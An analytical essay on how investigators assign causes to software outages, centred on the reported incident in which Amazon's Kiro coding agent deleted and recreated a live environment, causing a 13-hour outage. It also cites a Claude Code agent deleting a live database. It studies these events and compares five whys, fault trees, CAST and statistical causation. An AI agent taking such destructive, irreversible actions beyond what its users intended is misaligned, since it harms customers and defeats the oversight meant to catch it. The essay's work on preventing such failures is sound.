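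Neither method has a rule for when to stop. Investigators could go on to ask why nobody had fitted a strainer, or why Toyota bought that pump. They tend to stop when they find something that isn't working as it should and that their organisation can correct, preferably if correcting it would also prevent other failures. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed in 1990 that they also stop when an explanation seems familiar and they already know a cure.

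The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is required by law to establish the "cause or probable cause" of each transport accident it investigates, and it usually lists contributing factors too. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised what it had detected. The board nevertheless concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system while looking at a phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. The statement does not mention the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian, presumably because the board expected test software to make mistakes and thought Uber should have prepared for them.

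No such law covers most software outages, so the company that had the outage generally investigates it and decides what to publish. Amazon's internal procedure, called Correction of Error, includes the five whys.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025. The agent can write code and, if its user permits, change running systems. In December 2025 AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported that an AWS spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters on 20 February but attributed it to user error.

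Both sides also agree that an AI tool was involved, that the engineer using it had "broader permissions than expected", in Amazon's words, and that the outage was small. Amazon said the outage did not affect computing, storage or databases, and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the rest of the story, which comes from the newspaper's anonymous sources. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December, after engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the engineer's permissions. The engineer did not need a second person's approval for the change, although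 AWS would normally require it. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving a different duration. In its public statement, it disputed the cause of the outage but did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon never released its internal report on the outage, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders cannot check either version.

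The newspaper's sources also described a second incident. According to The Decoder, it involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools, while Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* attributes it to Kiro. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company therefore seems to accept that the incident took place but dispute where. Nobody has published enough about it to analyse its causes.

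Amazon's main reply was that the December outage was "user error, not AI error". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes the company as calling AI's involvement a "coincidence" and saying that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless its user changes that setting. After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to the live systems that customers use.

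Amazon has not said what the engineer authorised, and its statement is compatible with two accounts. If Kiro displayed its plan to delete the environment and the engineer approved it, "user error" is a fair description. If the engineer had switched off authorisation requests and let the agent work alone, as the senior employee's remark suggests, perhaps no human knew about the deletion until it had happened.

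### Five whys with two results

The table applies the five whys twice to the Kiro outage, taking the anonymous sources' account as true.

| | Asking about the agent's choice | Asking about permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why did Cost Explorer stop? Kiro deleted the environment it ran on. | Why did Cost Explorer stop? Kiro deleted the environment it ran on. |
| 2 | Why did Kiro delete it? Its plan for making the change was to delete and rebuild everything. | Why did the deletion go through? Kiro had the engineer's permissions, which allowed it. |
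| 3 | Why was that its plan? It gave too little weight to the customers using the service. | Why did they allow it? The engineer's role was broader than expected. |
| 4 | Why? Nothing in its instructions marked the environment as one to leave alone. | Why did nobody correct the role? AWS did not compare roles with what each job needed. |
| 5 | Why not? Kiro's developers relied on users to reject harmful steps. | Why did no colleague stop the change? AWS did not require a second approval for it. |
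| To correct | The agent | Access control |

The last three answers about the agent and the fourth about permissions are guesses. But the results differ because the investigators ask different questions after the same first answer. One asks why Kiro deleted the environment, and the other asks why it was able to. Both questions are sensible, and the method gives no reason to prefer either.

Where an investigator stops asking questions matters as much as the direction the questions take. A sixth question about permissions could be why AWS gave an agent an engineer's full permissions. Part of the answer may be haste, since Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week and closely tracked their progress. An investigator who stopped there would conclude that the root cause was the way Amazon introduced AI. A sixth question about the agent could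 be why its developers could not rely on the user, which leads back to the missing second approval.

### The best case for Amazon's answer

A fault tree shows why Amazon could reasonably stop at access control. Let *D* be the deletion of a live environment by mistake. For this to happen, someone's role must allow it (*R*), there must be no second approval (*N*), and something must issue the command. That could be Kiro (*K*), an engineer at a keyboard (*H*) or an ordinary script (*S*):

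*D* = *R* AND *N* AND (*K* OR *H* OR *S*)

The tree's minimal cut sets are {*R*, *N*, *K*}, {*R*, *N*, *H*} and {*R*, *N*, *S*}. The overly broad role (*R*) and the missing approval (*N*) are in all three, while Kiro (*K*) is in only one. If AWS had banned Kiro and changed nothing else, the same engineer could still have deleted the environment with a mistyped command.

This reasoning can hold even if agents make most of the mistakes. Suppose over several years agents would issue ten mistaken deletion commands, engineers one and scripts one. A ban on agents would leave two outages. Access controls that stop nine mistaken deletions in ten would leave 1.2 on average. But if the controls stopped only half, six outages would remain, and the ban would work better. Amazon's answer therefore depends on how well access control works and how often agents make such mistakes. The company told the Financial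 Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

Other incidents support the claim that this kind of failure does not require AI. In October 2025, a bug in AWS's automation software caused a 15-hour outage that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services. That outage was far more serious than the one in December. The absurd bills of July 2026 also appeared in Cost Explorer, and AWS traced them to a configuration change. No AI tool appears in the account of the incident that Heaton retells.

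People with no stake in Kiro's reputation have also treated permissions as the main problem. Kashif Nazir, an architect at the software company Cloudhouse, told LeadDev that the "scarier problem is agents being handed permissions no one properly thought through". *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accident outside Amazon. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the agent began deleting the live site, including a database with years of course data. Nolan says the root cause was a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out changes from start to finish.

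An agent can also remain useful with restricted permissions. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that Kiro's own engineers use to diagnose faults in their service. It only reads data in 96.9% of its actions, and the team can put the rest behind additional checks. If most agents' work is like this, strict limits on the few actions that change something would barely reduce their usefulness.

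### It could have happened without AI, but it didn't

Gizmodo objects to Amazon's argument on the grounds that no person made the error, although a person could have. In the fault tree, *H* and *S* were 0 on the day of the outage and *K* was 1. The deletion would not have happened without Kiro's command, so Kiro's action was a but-for cause of the outage. Likewise, a driver who runs a red light cannot deny having caused the crash by pointing out that other drivers run red lights too.

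Amazon's defenders can reply that the company was talking about prevention, and that "user error, not AI" means AWS should correct its access controls, regardless of what happened that day in December. I think this reply works for the part about access controls, but not for the words "not AI". Other tools could cause the same fault, which is a good reason to fix the permissions first, but it isn't evidence that the tool in use made no difference.

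To justify calling AI's involvement a coincidence, Amazon would need the stronger claim that an engineer with ordinary tools would probably have deleted the environment too. Giving the agent the same task again many times would partly test this. The blog post *Entirely Foreseeable AWS Outages* (rysiek, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the claim. Ordinary automation tools such as Ansible and Puppet generally behave the same way every time, so engineers can test them thoroughly and fix their bugs, while an agent may respond differently to the same request. An engineer using Ansible would also have had to write the instruction to delete the environment, whereas Kiro reportedly came up with it.

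Ordinary software can also behave unexpectedly, as the October outage showed. Limits on permissions work regardless of what an agent tries to do, so an agent's unpredictability makes Amazon's remedy more important. But that unpredictability also makes "coincidence" a less believable explanation for the AI's involvement, because an unpredictable tool adds its own risk.

### When an interested party names the cause

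Amazon sells Kiro to its cloud customers, who would worry if they heard that it had taken down one of Amazon's own services. Quinn (2026) notes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that AWS normally responds to an outage with a terse notice, followed by a summary if the outage was serious. After the reports about AI, Amazon published two posts in three weeks to correct the Financial Times. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, could not recall Amazon ever demanding a correction about a routine outage.

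The second post concerned Amazon's shopping website, which had four serious incidents within a week in early March 2026. One kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that another, on 2 March, produced wrong delivery times and caused about 120,000 lost orders. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) reports that an internal document for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

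Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that in the one incident involving AI tools "the cause was unrelated to AI". But in the same post, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". If the engineer would not have made the mistake without this advice, AI was a but-for cause. Amazon's wording makes sense only if "the cause" means the root cause, which the company identified as systems that let one engineer's mistake spread too far.

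One could also call the outdated wiki the root cause, since it might have misled a human reader too. But an experienced engineer might have noticed the page's age and distrusted it, while an AI tool may give advice without showing how old its source is. It is also unclear from the word "inferred" whether the wiki contained the mistake at all.

The Safety Mag describes a 90-day period that then followed, in which engineers working on critical parts of Amazon's shop needed additional approvals. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both can be true if the new rules apply to everyone who changes those systems, with or without AI. Such rules would also fit Amazon's view that its safeguards were the problem.

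A commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make an explanation false. Grigorev, who had lost his own data and had no product to protect, also put much of the blame on missing safeguards. The NTSB, which didn't work for Uber, named the human operator. The people who spoke to the Financial Times may have had motives as well, since Gizmodo reports that many Amazon engineers would have preferred other companies' tools. A source without a stake can also be unreliable. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats Kiro's actions as central to the outage. But an AI system wrote the entry, and its claim that Kiro's changes were "unauthorized" fits poorly with the reports that Kiro had the engineer's permissions.

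Amazon could settle much of this by publishing its internal report on the December outage, including what Kiro showed the engineer and what the engineer approved. Until it does, its admission that the engineer's access was too broad deserves more trust than its denial that AI was to blame, because the admission is embarrassing for a cloud company and the denial helps it sell agents.

### Choosing a cause because someone can fix it

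If investigators stop tracing causes when they reach one they know how to fix, then what they call the root cause depends on which fixes they have. AWS could introduce a peer review requirement within days, but nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will never choose a destructive plan. If someone invented a reliable way to do this next year, an investigator would have a good reason to name the agent as the root cause of the December outage, although nothing about the outage would have changed.

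Supporters of the root-cause view can accept this. They investigate to prevent outages, and a cause that nobody can correct is of little use to them. A doctor treating a patient with lung disease asks about smoking before asking about genes, even if both contributed. (Some safety researchers go further and argue that complex accidents have no root cause.) A company goes wrong when it uses a conclusion about what to repair to answer a reporter who asked what happened.

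The rule about fixability also supports Amazon less than it would other companies. A business that buys a coding agent can usually change only the agent's settings and permissions. Amazon makes Kiro, so it could also change the agent itself, for example by making it always ask before deleting a live environment, whatever the user's settings.

If the root cause is what the investigation proposes to correct, "user error" is also the wrong name for what Amazon found. The Decoder thought that adding safeguards only after the incidents was hard to reconcile with the company's claim of user error. Amazon can answer that missing peer review is an access problem, as it had said all along, but then the root cause was AWS's own rules for access to production. An engineer with too many permissions usually did not grant them, and no individual engineer decides whether changes need a second approval.

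If an AI model had written Microsoft's July change, an investigator using this approach would probably stop at the load tests, which Microsoft could easily improve. But suppose the investigator found that the same model had made similar locking mistakes in several other Microsoft services. Better tests for the gateway would not protect those services, so the model would be the more useful place to stop.

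## The view that accidents are failures of control, not of a component

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks investigators go wrong when they pick one factor to correct. In her view, an accident shows that the controls on the whole system were too weak, and investigators should find out why each control was ineffective. By this reasoning, Amazon did not need to choose between user error and AI error, because Kiro's deletion of the environment, the engineer's broad permissions and the pressure to use AI all belong in the explanation of the AWS outage.

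### Safety as a matter of control

Leveson introduced her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Older methods such as the fault tree mostly assume that an accident begins when something breaks. But software does not wear out, as Leveson points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). In an accident, the software has usually done what its developers intended, but that behavior was unsafe in the system around it. An accident can therefore happen even when every part works as designed.

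Her example is a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. A protection system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded, although no physical safety device had failed up to that moment.

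STAMP describes such an accident as the violation of a safety constraint, a limit the system must stay within, such as a maximum pressure. For Microsoft's gateway, one constraint could be that the loss of some servers must never overload the others. On 12 November, Microsoft's traffic management moved users to healthy servers, as it was meant to, and in doing so violated this constraint.

Controllers have to enforce the constraints. A controller can be a person, a program, a management team or a regulator. It issues control actions to the process below it and receives feedback about the results. In a hierarchical control structure, a regulator controls a company, the company's managers control its operators, and the operators control a machine. Setting a budget or a target is a control action in this structure, as is turning a valve.

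Every controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the current state of what it controls. A person keeps this picture in their head, and a program may keep it in a few variables. Many accidents happen because the picture is wrong. The operators at Moerdijk added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and they had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They also believed, like the plant's designers, that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Similarly, load tests on weaker machines gave Microsoft's engineers a false picture of how the July update would behave on newer ones.

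If an AI model had written the July change, an investigator using STAMP would list the faulty code as one unsafe action and its approval and worldwide rollout as others. The reasons Microsoft's safeguards did not contain the defect would mostly be the same if an engineer had written the code. The reviewer's process model might be an exception, because people may check AI-written code less carefully than a new colleague's, or understand it less well.

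### The steps of CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the investigation method that Leveson built on STAMP. Her *CAST Handbook* of 2019 has five steps, which the software developer Joel Parker Henderson summarises in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a page on the site Ecosyste.ms:

1. Collect the basic information. Investigators define the system and the loss, name the hazard (the dangerous state that led to the loss) and the constraints that would have prevented it, and describe the events without drawing conclusions.
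2. Draw the control structure that was supposed to prevent this hazard.
3. Examine each component of the structure. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what to record: its responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context in which it acted and the flaws in its process model.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, commercial pressure, or changes over time that nobody reviewed.
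5. Recommend changes, make someone responsible for each, and set up a way to find out whether they work.

Investigators also write down the questions each step raises. The handbook warns them about hindsight, which often shows in phrases such as "should have" and "if only". "The engineer should have read the plan" describes something that might have prevented an outage but doesn't explain why a competent engineer didn't read it.

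### A CAST analysis of the Kiro outage

A proper CAST analysis relies on interviews with the people involved. No such interviews are public for the Kiro outage, so many of the reasons given below are guesses, and the analysis assumes the anonymous sources' account is true.

The loss is that customers in one Chinese region could not see their spending for 13 hours. The hazard is a live service whose environment is gone and has no running replacement. The constraint that would have prevented it is that no person or program may delete a live environment until a replacement works.

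In the control structure, Amazon's leadership controls its engineers through targets and rules, and receives feedback that includes figures on how many developers use AI each week. The engineer controls Kiro by giving it a task and approving or rejecting its actions, and receives feedback through the plans and results Kiro displays. Kiro controls the environment through commands and receives their output. The permission system and peer review also count as controllers, because either can stop a command or a change before it reaches the live service.

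| Controller | Unsafe action or missing constraint | Why it may have seemed reasonable | Unknown | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Deleted a live environment with no replacement running | Rebuilding from scratch is a normal repair for test systems | Whether Kiro had any information that the environment was live | Label live environments, and block their deletion until a replacement works |
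| Engineer | Let Kiro make the change without stopping the deletion | Kiro may have handled earlier tasks well | What Kiro displayed and what the engineer approved | Display the effect on customers with every request for approval |
| Permission system | Allowed the deletion | AWS regarded the agent as an extension of the engineer | Who set up the role, and why it was so broad | Give each agent its own role, limited to its task |
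| Peer review | Did not require a second person's approval | The change may have looked routine | Why the usual requirement did not apply | Require approval for every destructive change, whoever or whatever makes it |
| Leadership | Set a target for AI use without, as far as outsiders know, a matching limit on what agents may do | Staff learn a new tool by using it | Whether leaders tracked mistakes as closely as use | Report mistakes and near misses alongside use |

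Amazon's phrase "user error" covers only the engineer's part in the outage, just as a headline blaming the agent covers only Kiro's. AWS's new training and peer review deal with the engineer and the missing approval, but Amazon mentioned no change to Kiro or the adoption target in its statements about the outage. TechRadar reports that the target could rise as more developers use AI.

The entry on peer review is puzzling because The Decoder reports that a second person's approval was normally required, yet AWS made peer review mandatory only after the outage. The earlier rule may have covered changes that engineers made by hand but not those made through an agent, or it may not have applied to this service. If it did apply and people routinely ignored it, making it mandatory again will achieve little.

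The fourth step shows a flaw that isn't in any single row of the table. Kiro's developers could rely on the user to reject harmful steps, the engineer could rely on the permission system to block anything really dangerous, and whoever designed the permissions could rely on an experienced engineer's judgement. Each had a sensible reason to expect protection from elsewhere, but if the engineer let the agent work alone, nobody was checking. This is a guess about AWS, but any company that gives an agent its user's permissions could have the same arrangement.

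A CAST analysis would also examine the recovery. The deletion explains why Cost Explorer stopped, but not why it stayed down for 13 hours even though Kiro planned to recreate the environment. Perhaps the environment depended on settings that nobody had written down, or the engineers took a long time to notice what was missing. With a tested backup, the same deletion might have interrupted the service for only a few minutes.

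The recommendations need feedback too. If agents propose dozens of changes a day, reviewers may start approving them without reading them. AWS could check for this by occasionally inserting a harmful plan into a practice environment and recording how often reviewers reject it.

### Whether an agent is a controller or a tool

AWS treated Kiro as a tool when it gave the agent the engineer's permissions. In STAMP, Kiro is a controller, because it selects actions using information about the system it acts on. Thermostats and ordinary deployment scripts are controllers too, so calling Kiro one does not imply that it understands its work or deserves blame.

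Agents and scripts differ in where a company can put the constraints. The author of a deployment script fixes most of its actions in advance, so a colleague can read it and find the line that deletes an environment. An agent works out its actions as it runs, so there may be no such line to find beforehand. Most of the limits therefore have to be outside the agent, in its permissions or in a check on each plan. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the AI model in use. AWS would have violated this constraint if it let an agent with an engineer's full permissions work without review.

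Treating the agent as a controller also draws attention to the information it gives people. Somarouthu describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. In less than 14 minutes, the Kiro team's diagnostic agent had produced a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step, and the engineer on call only had to type one sentence. This is probably better than a tired person searching through logs, but the engineer's understanding of the fault now comes mainly from the agent. If the diagnosis is wrong, the engineer may reasonably approve a harmful repair, and an investigator who treats the agent as just a tool will record a human error. Something similar happened in Amazon's shop when an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated wiki.

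An agent still differs from a human controller. Leveson assigns responsibility, authority and accountability to each controller in an organisation. AWS can give Kiro a task and permissions, but it cannot hold Kiro to account as it would an engineer, so a person has to answer for what the agent does. Investigators also can't interview an agent as they would a person, because the explanation it gives may have little to do with how it arrived at the command. Logs of the information available to it are better evidence.

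*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise notes that AI components differ from human ones in many important respects. It leaves open whether categories based on Leveson's methods can cover every way people might lose control of very advanced AI.

### The argument against root causes and blame

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied medical accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that it is a mistake to attribute an accident in a complex system to a root cause. Such systems have many layers of defence, so a single fault rarely does much harm. But they always contain small faults, and a disaster happens when several of these combine, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. Microsoft's gateway, with its dormant defect and years of "acceptable failures", fits this description well.

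The counterfactual view agrees with Cook so far, since it also finds several causes. Cook, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and the engineer David Woods also explain why people still settle on one. Someone who knows how an accident ended sees the warning signs clearly, while the people involved saw them among hundreds of other signals. In hindsight, the last person who could have prevented the accident looks careless. Dekker recommends assuming that people's actions made sense to them at the time, given their goals and what they knew. He treats "human error" as the starting point of an investigation. Cook and Woods distinguished a "first story", in which someone made a mistake, from a "second story" about the conditions that made the mistake likely.

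Their case against blame is mainly practical. An engineer who expects punishment has a reason to hide that they turned off an agent's requests for authorisation. If they do, the company never finds out that half the team has done the same, and evidence for the next investigation is lost.

This argument is strongest for systems with many defences. In a simple machine like Ohno's, one repair may prevent nearly every repeat of the failure, and calling the missing strainer the root cause does little harm. The argument also doesn't excuse deliberate recklessness. Dekker has written about how organisations can hold people to account without making them hide mistakes.

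The argument also doesn't justify a company leaving its product out of a report. Blame-free investigation protects people so that they will say what happened, and an AI model needs no such protection. When someone at Amazon deleted "GenAI-assisted changes" from the list of factors before a meeting, attendees were denied the kind of information a blame-free process is supposed to collect.

In the 1980s, the American sociologist Charles Perrow came close to concluding that disasters caused by combinations of ordinary faults are unavoidable. He argued that accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same two properties, arguing that simpler designs with looser connections can usually achieve the same basic goals. For Microsoft, that could mean regional units that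 really are separate, even if they use spare capacity less efficiently.

### AcciMap and FRAM

*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists STAMP with CAST as one of four widely used methods of this kind. Two of the others, AcciMap and FRAM, would organise the analysis of an AI outage differently.

Jens Rasmussen introduced AcciMap in 1997. Investigators using it arrange an accident's contributing factors on levels and draw arrows between them. Read's *Why do work systems fail* uses six levels, from governments through regulators, companies, supervisors and workers down to equipment and surroundings. For the Uber crash in Arizona, the state's weak oversight of test cars would go near the top, Uber's decision to disable some of the car's safety systems at the company level, and the operator's phone use further down. An AcciMap is easier to draw than a control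 structure because investigators do not have to identify feedback and process models. Without these, however, it can show that Amazon's adoption target influenced the engineer but not what information the leadership was missing.

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. An analyst using it lists the functions that people and machines carry out, such as "move traffic to another gateway", and works out what each needs to work and how its performance normally varies. An accident can happen when several normal variations reinforce one another. The method suits the Microsoft outage, in which maintenance, a failover and a busy morning were all routine. Hollnagel also wants safety researchers to study why work usually goes well, an approach he calls Safety-II. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, disputes his account and defends her own, so even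 researchers who reject root causes disagree about what should replace them.

### What researchers have found when applying STAMP to AI

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) presents a complete CAST analysis of an AI incident. A health system used a model to score patients for a programme that gave extra care to people at high risk. The model automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile. Its developers had trained it to predict insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need, but some groups use less care than they need. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

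Beyond the model's scores, Walsh and Schulker found that administrators had approved a model they could not inspect, and that administrators, doctors and developers all lacked feedback on how well it worked in practice. Letting doctors make the final decision might have changed little, because they trusted the model and showed a similar bias when they assigned patients themselves. AWS's mandatory peer review could have the same weakness if reviewers trust the agent or share the mistaken assumptions behind its actions.

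Most of the other recent work uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which applies STAMP before anything has gone wrong. Analysts draw the control structure and ask, for each control action, whether harm could follow if the controller fails to issue it, issues it in the wrong situation, gets the timing or order wrong, or stops it too early or too late.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published scenario in which a company has to keep control of an AI model that may act against it. The paper concludes that STPA can identify causal factors that less structured methods may miss, and recommends it as a supplement to existing safety measures. Because the analysis covers only one scenario, it cannot show how often STPA finds factors that those methods miss.

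*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers carry out safety analyses. The control structure includes the language model, the programs that validate its output, a gate for exporting reports and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a false description that influences the analysis, and a report released with unresolved errors. These are faults in record-keeping and approval, much like those that matter in the Kiro case, and a more capable model would not remove them.

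Two presentations at an MIT workshop in March 2026 directly concerned infrastructure failures. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) had participants draw the control structure of a software outage, with the engineers who respond to it as controllers. In *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Pimentel and Guska (2026) looked at how fleets of self-driving cars should behave at intersections when infrastructure fails, a case in which AI could make an outage worse without having started it.

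It is still unclear how much better these methods are than the alternatives. Leveson writes that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP, an older method common in the chemical industry, and that the published ones have weaknesses. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) asks whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems at all. It also warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake a system that passes it for a safe one.

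Another worry is that investigators can describe any accident as a failure of control, because some additional control would always have prevented it. Calling peer review a missing constraint in the Kiro outage is informative only if a reviewer would probably have stopped the deletion. That is a counterfactual claim, so investigators using CAST still need the but-for test, and CAST helps them decide where to apply it.

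### Counting control flaws

Explaining an outage by its control structure will frustrate a reporter who wants to know whether AI caused it. It is a bigger problem for a regulator who wants to know whether such outages are becoming more common, because the regulator must either count each outage or leave it out. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), an entry on the Kiro outage in a public collection of AI incidents, has a field for the entity presented as the main cause, which an automatic classifier filled in with "AI". That answer is easy to count, but it leaves out the permissions and the missing approval.

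Supporters of Leveson's approach can reply that one can count control flaws instead. Walsh and Schulker showed that at least part of this is possible by sorting 100 cases of harm or near harm from the same database into 7 kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard. The most common losses were injury or death and damage to property, often because a machine did not keep a safe distance from something. Other common losses involved people's freedom, or their income and benefits. They concluded that neither the losses nor the hazards were specific to AI, although the unsafe actions behind them might be.

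The same could work for outages. The table codes three of them for four flaws.

| Control flaw | Kiro outage | Amazon shop incident with AI advice | Microsoft 365 outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system issued the unsafe action | Yes, according to anonymous sources | No | No, according to Microsoft |
| An AI system gave someone wrong information | Unknown | Yes | No, according to Microsoft |
| A change needed no second approval | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
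| Safeguards let a local fault spread | No | Yes | Yes |

An AI system issued the unsafe action in one of these three outages and misinformed someone in another. Weak safeguards let a fault spread in two of them. Three outages are far too few for statistics, but a regulator would learn more from a few hundred coded this way than from a single total of "AI outages". The regulator could see, for example, that wrong advice from AI was becoming more common while destructive commands were becoming rarer, which would call for different remedies.

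Coding still requires a criterion. Walsh and Schulker included only incidents in which AI played a "meaningful role", so someone had to decide what counted as meaningful before they could code anything. A regulator could avoid this by coding every large outage, with or without AI, but companies would have to disclose much more than Amazon did about Kiro. Analysts would also have to agree on the codes, which is far from certain. If a law required a single number, the regulator would still have to choose which flaws to include. Counting only outages in which an AI system issued the unsafe action would leave out the one that began with an outdated wiki.

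Courts and insurers, by contrast, must establish who was responsible and for how much. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record of what autonomous agents did, which could serve both a blame-free analysis and a claim for damages. This is sensible, since both need to know who or what issued each command. But people have a reason to keep things out of a record that can decide who pays. An engineer may leave out why they stopped reading an agent's plans, although automatic logs of the agent's commands are fairly safe from such omissions.

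## The view that AI's part shows only in the rate of outages

Investigators can often tell from a log that an AI model wrote a faulty line of code, but not whether an engineer with the same task would have made the same mistake. People who hold the statistical view think this question has no reliable answer for a single outage. They would compare how often outages happen with and without AI, much as doctors showed that smoking is dangerous by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers.

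### Causes that raise a probability

Most smokers never get lung cancer, and most AI-written changes never cause an outage. Theories of probabilistic causation, which the philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes developed in the twentieth century, therefore require only that a cause makes its effect more likely. In the simplest version, *C* is a cause of *E* if

*P*(*E* | *C*) > *P*(*E* | not *C*)

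where *P*(*E* | *C*) is the probability of *E* given that *C* has happened.

This view would count some mere correlations as causes. A storm is more likely when the barometer has fallen, but low air pressure causes both. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Deadline pressure, for example, may lead teams to use AI more and test less. Their services would then fail more often even if the AI's code were as good as anyone's.

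Confounding can also make AI look safer than it is. Suppose 1% of routine changes and 5% of difficult ones fail, whoever writes them. The AI writes 900 routine changes and 100 difficult ones, so 9 + 5 = 14 of its changes fail. Engineers write 500 of each kind, and 5 + 25 = 30 of theirs fail. The AI seems to cut the failure rate by more than half, although it makes no difference. Comparing changes of the same difficulty corrects the error, but only if someone recorded which changes were difficult.

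Judea Pearl writes *P*(*E* | do(*C*)) for the probability of *E* if someone brings *C* about regardless of the usual reasons for it. AI raises the risk in the causal sense if a failure is more likely when we make the AI write a change than when we make an engineer write it. A company could measure this by tossing a coin to decide who writes each change, so that deadlines and difficulty don't affect the choice. Without such an experiment, researchers have to adjust for every confounder they can think of and hope they haven't missed an important one.

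### From a rate to a share of failures

The relative risk, *RR*, is the failure rate with AI divided by the failure rate without it. From this, epidemiologists calculate the attributable fraction, the share of failures among AI-written changes that would not have occurred without the AI:

attributable fraction = (*RR* − 1)/*RR*

If 4% of AI-written changes fail and 1% would have failed without AI, the relative risk is 4 and the attributable fraction is 3/4. For every four failures, we would expect one even without AI.

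Pearl's probability of necessity applies the same idea to a single case. Given that an AI wrote a change and the change failed, it is the probability that there would have been no failure without the AI. This is the but-for test with a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. The probability of necessity equals the attributable fraction if there is no confounding and if AI never prevents a failure, meaning that the AI also gets wrong any change an engineer would have got wrong.

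The second assumption is doubtful for software, because a model might never mistype a server's name and yet often misjudge how processes lock a shared resource. Suppose 60 of 2,000 AI-written changes fail, and 40 would have failed if engineers had written them. If the AI never prevents a failure, those 40 are among the 60, and only the other 20, or one third, happened because AI wrote the changes. At the other extreme, the AI prevents all 40 of the engineers' failures and causes 60 different ones. None of the 60 would then have happened if engineers had written the changes, although the failure rates are the same in both cases.

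Jin Tian and Pearl worked out in 2000 how far the probability of necessity can range. If there is no confounding, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the failure rates with and without AI, then

max(0, (*RR* − 1)/*RR*) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁)

With rates of 3% and 2%, the lower bound is 1/3 and the upper bound is 1. The upper bound is always 1 for failures this rare, so the attributable fraction is a minimum, not a best estimate. Even a model that halves the number of failures could be a but-for cause of every remaining failure.

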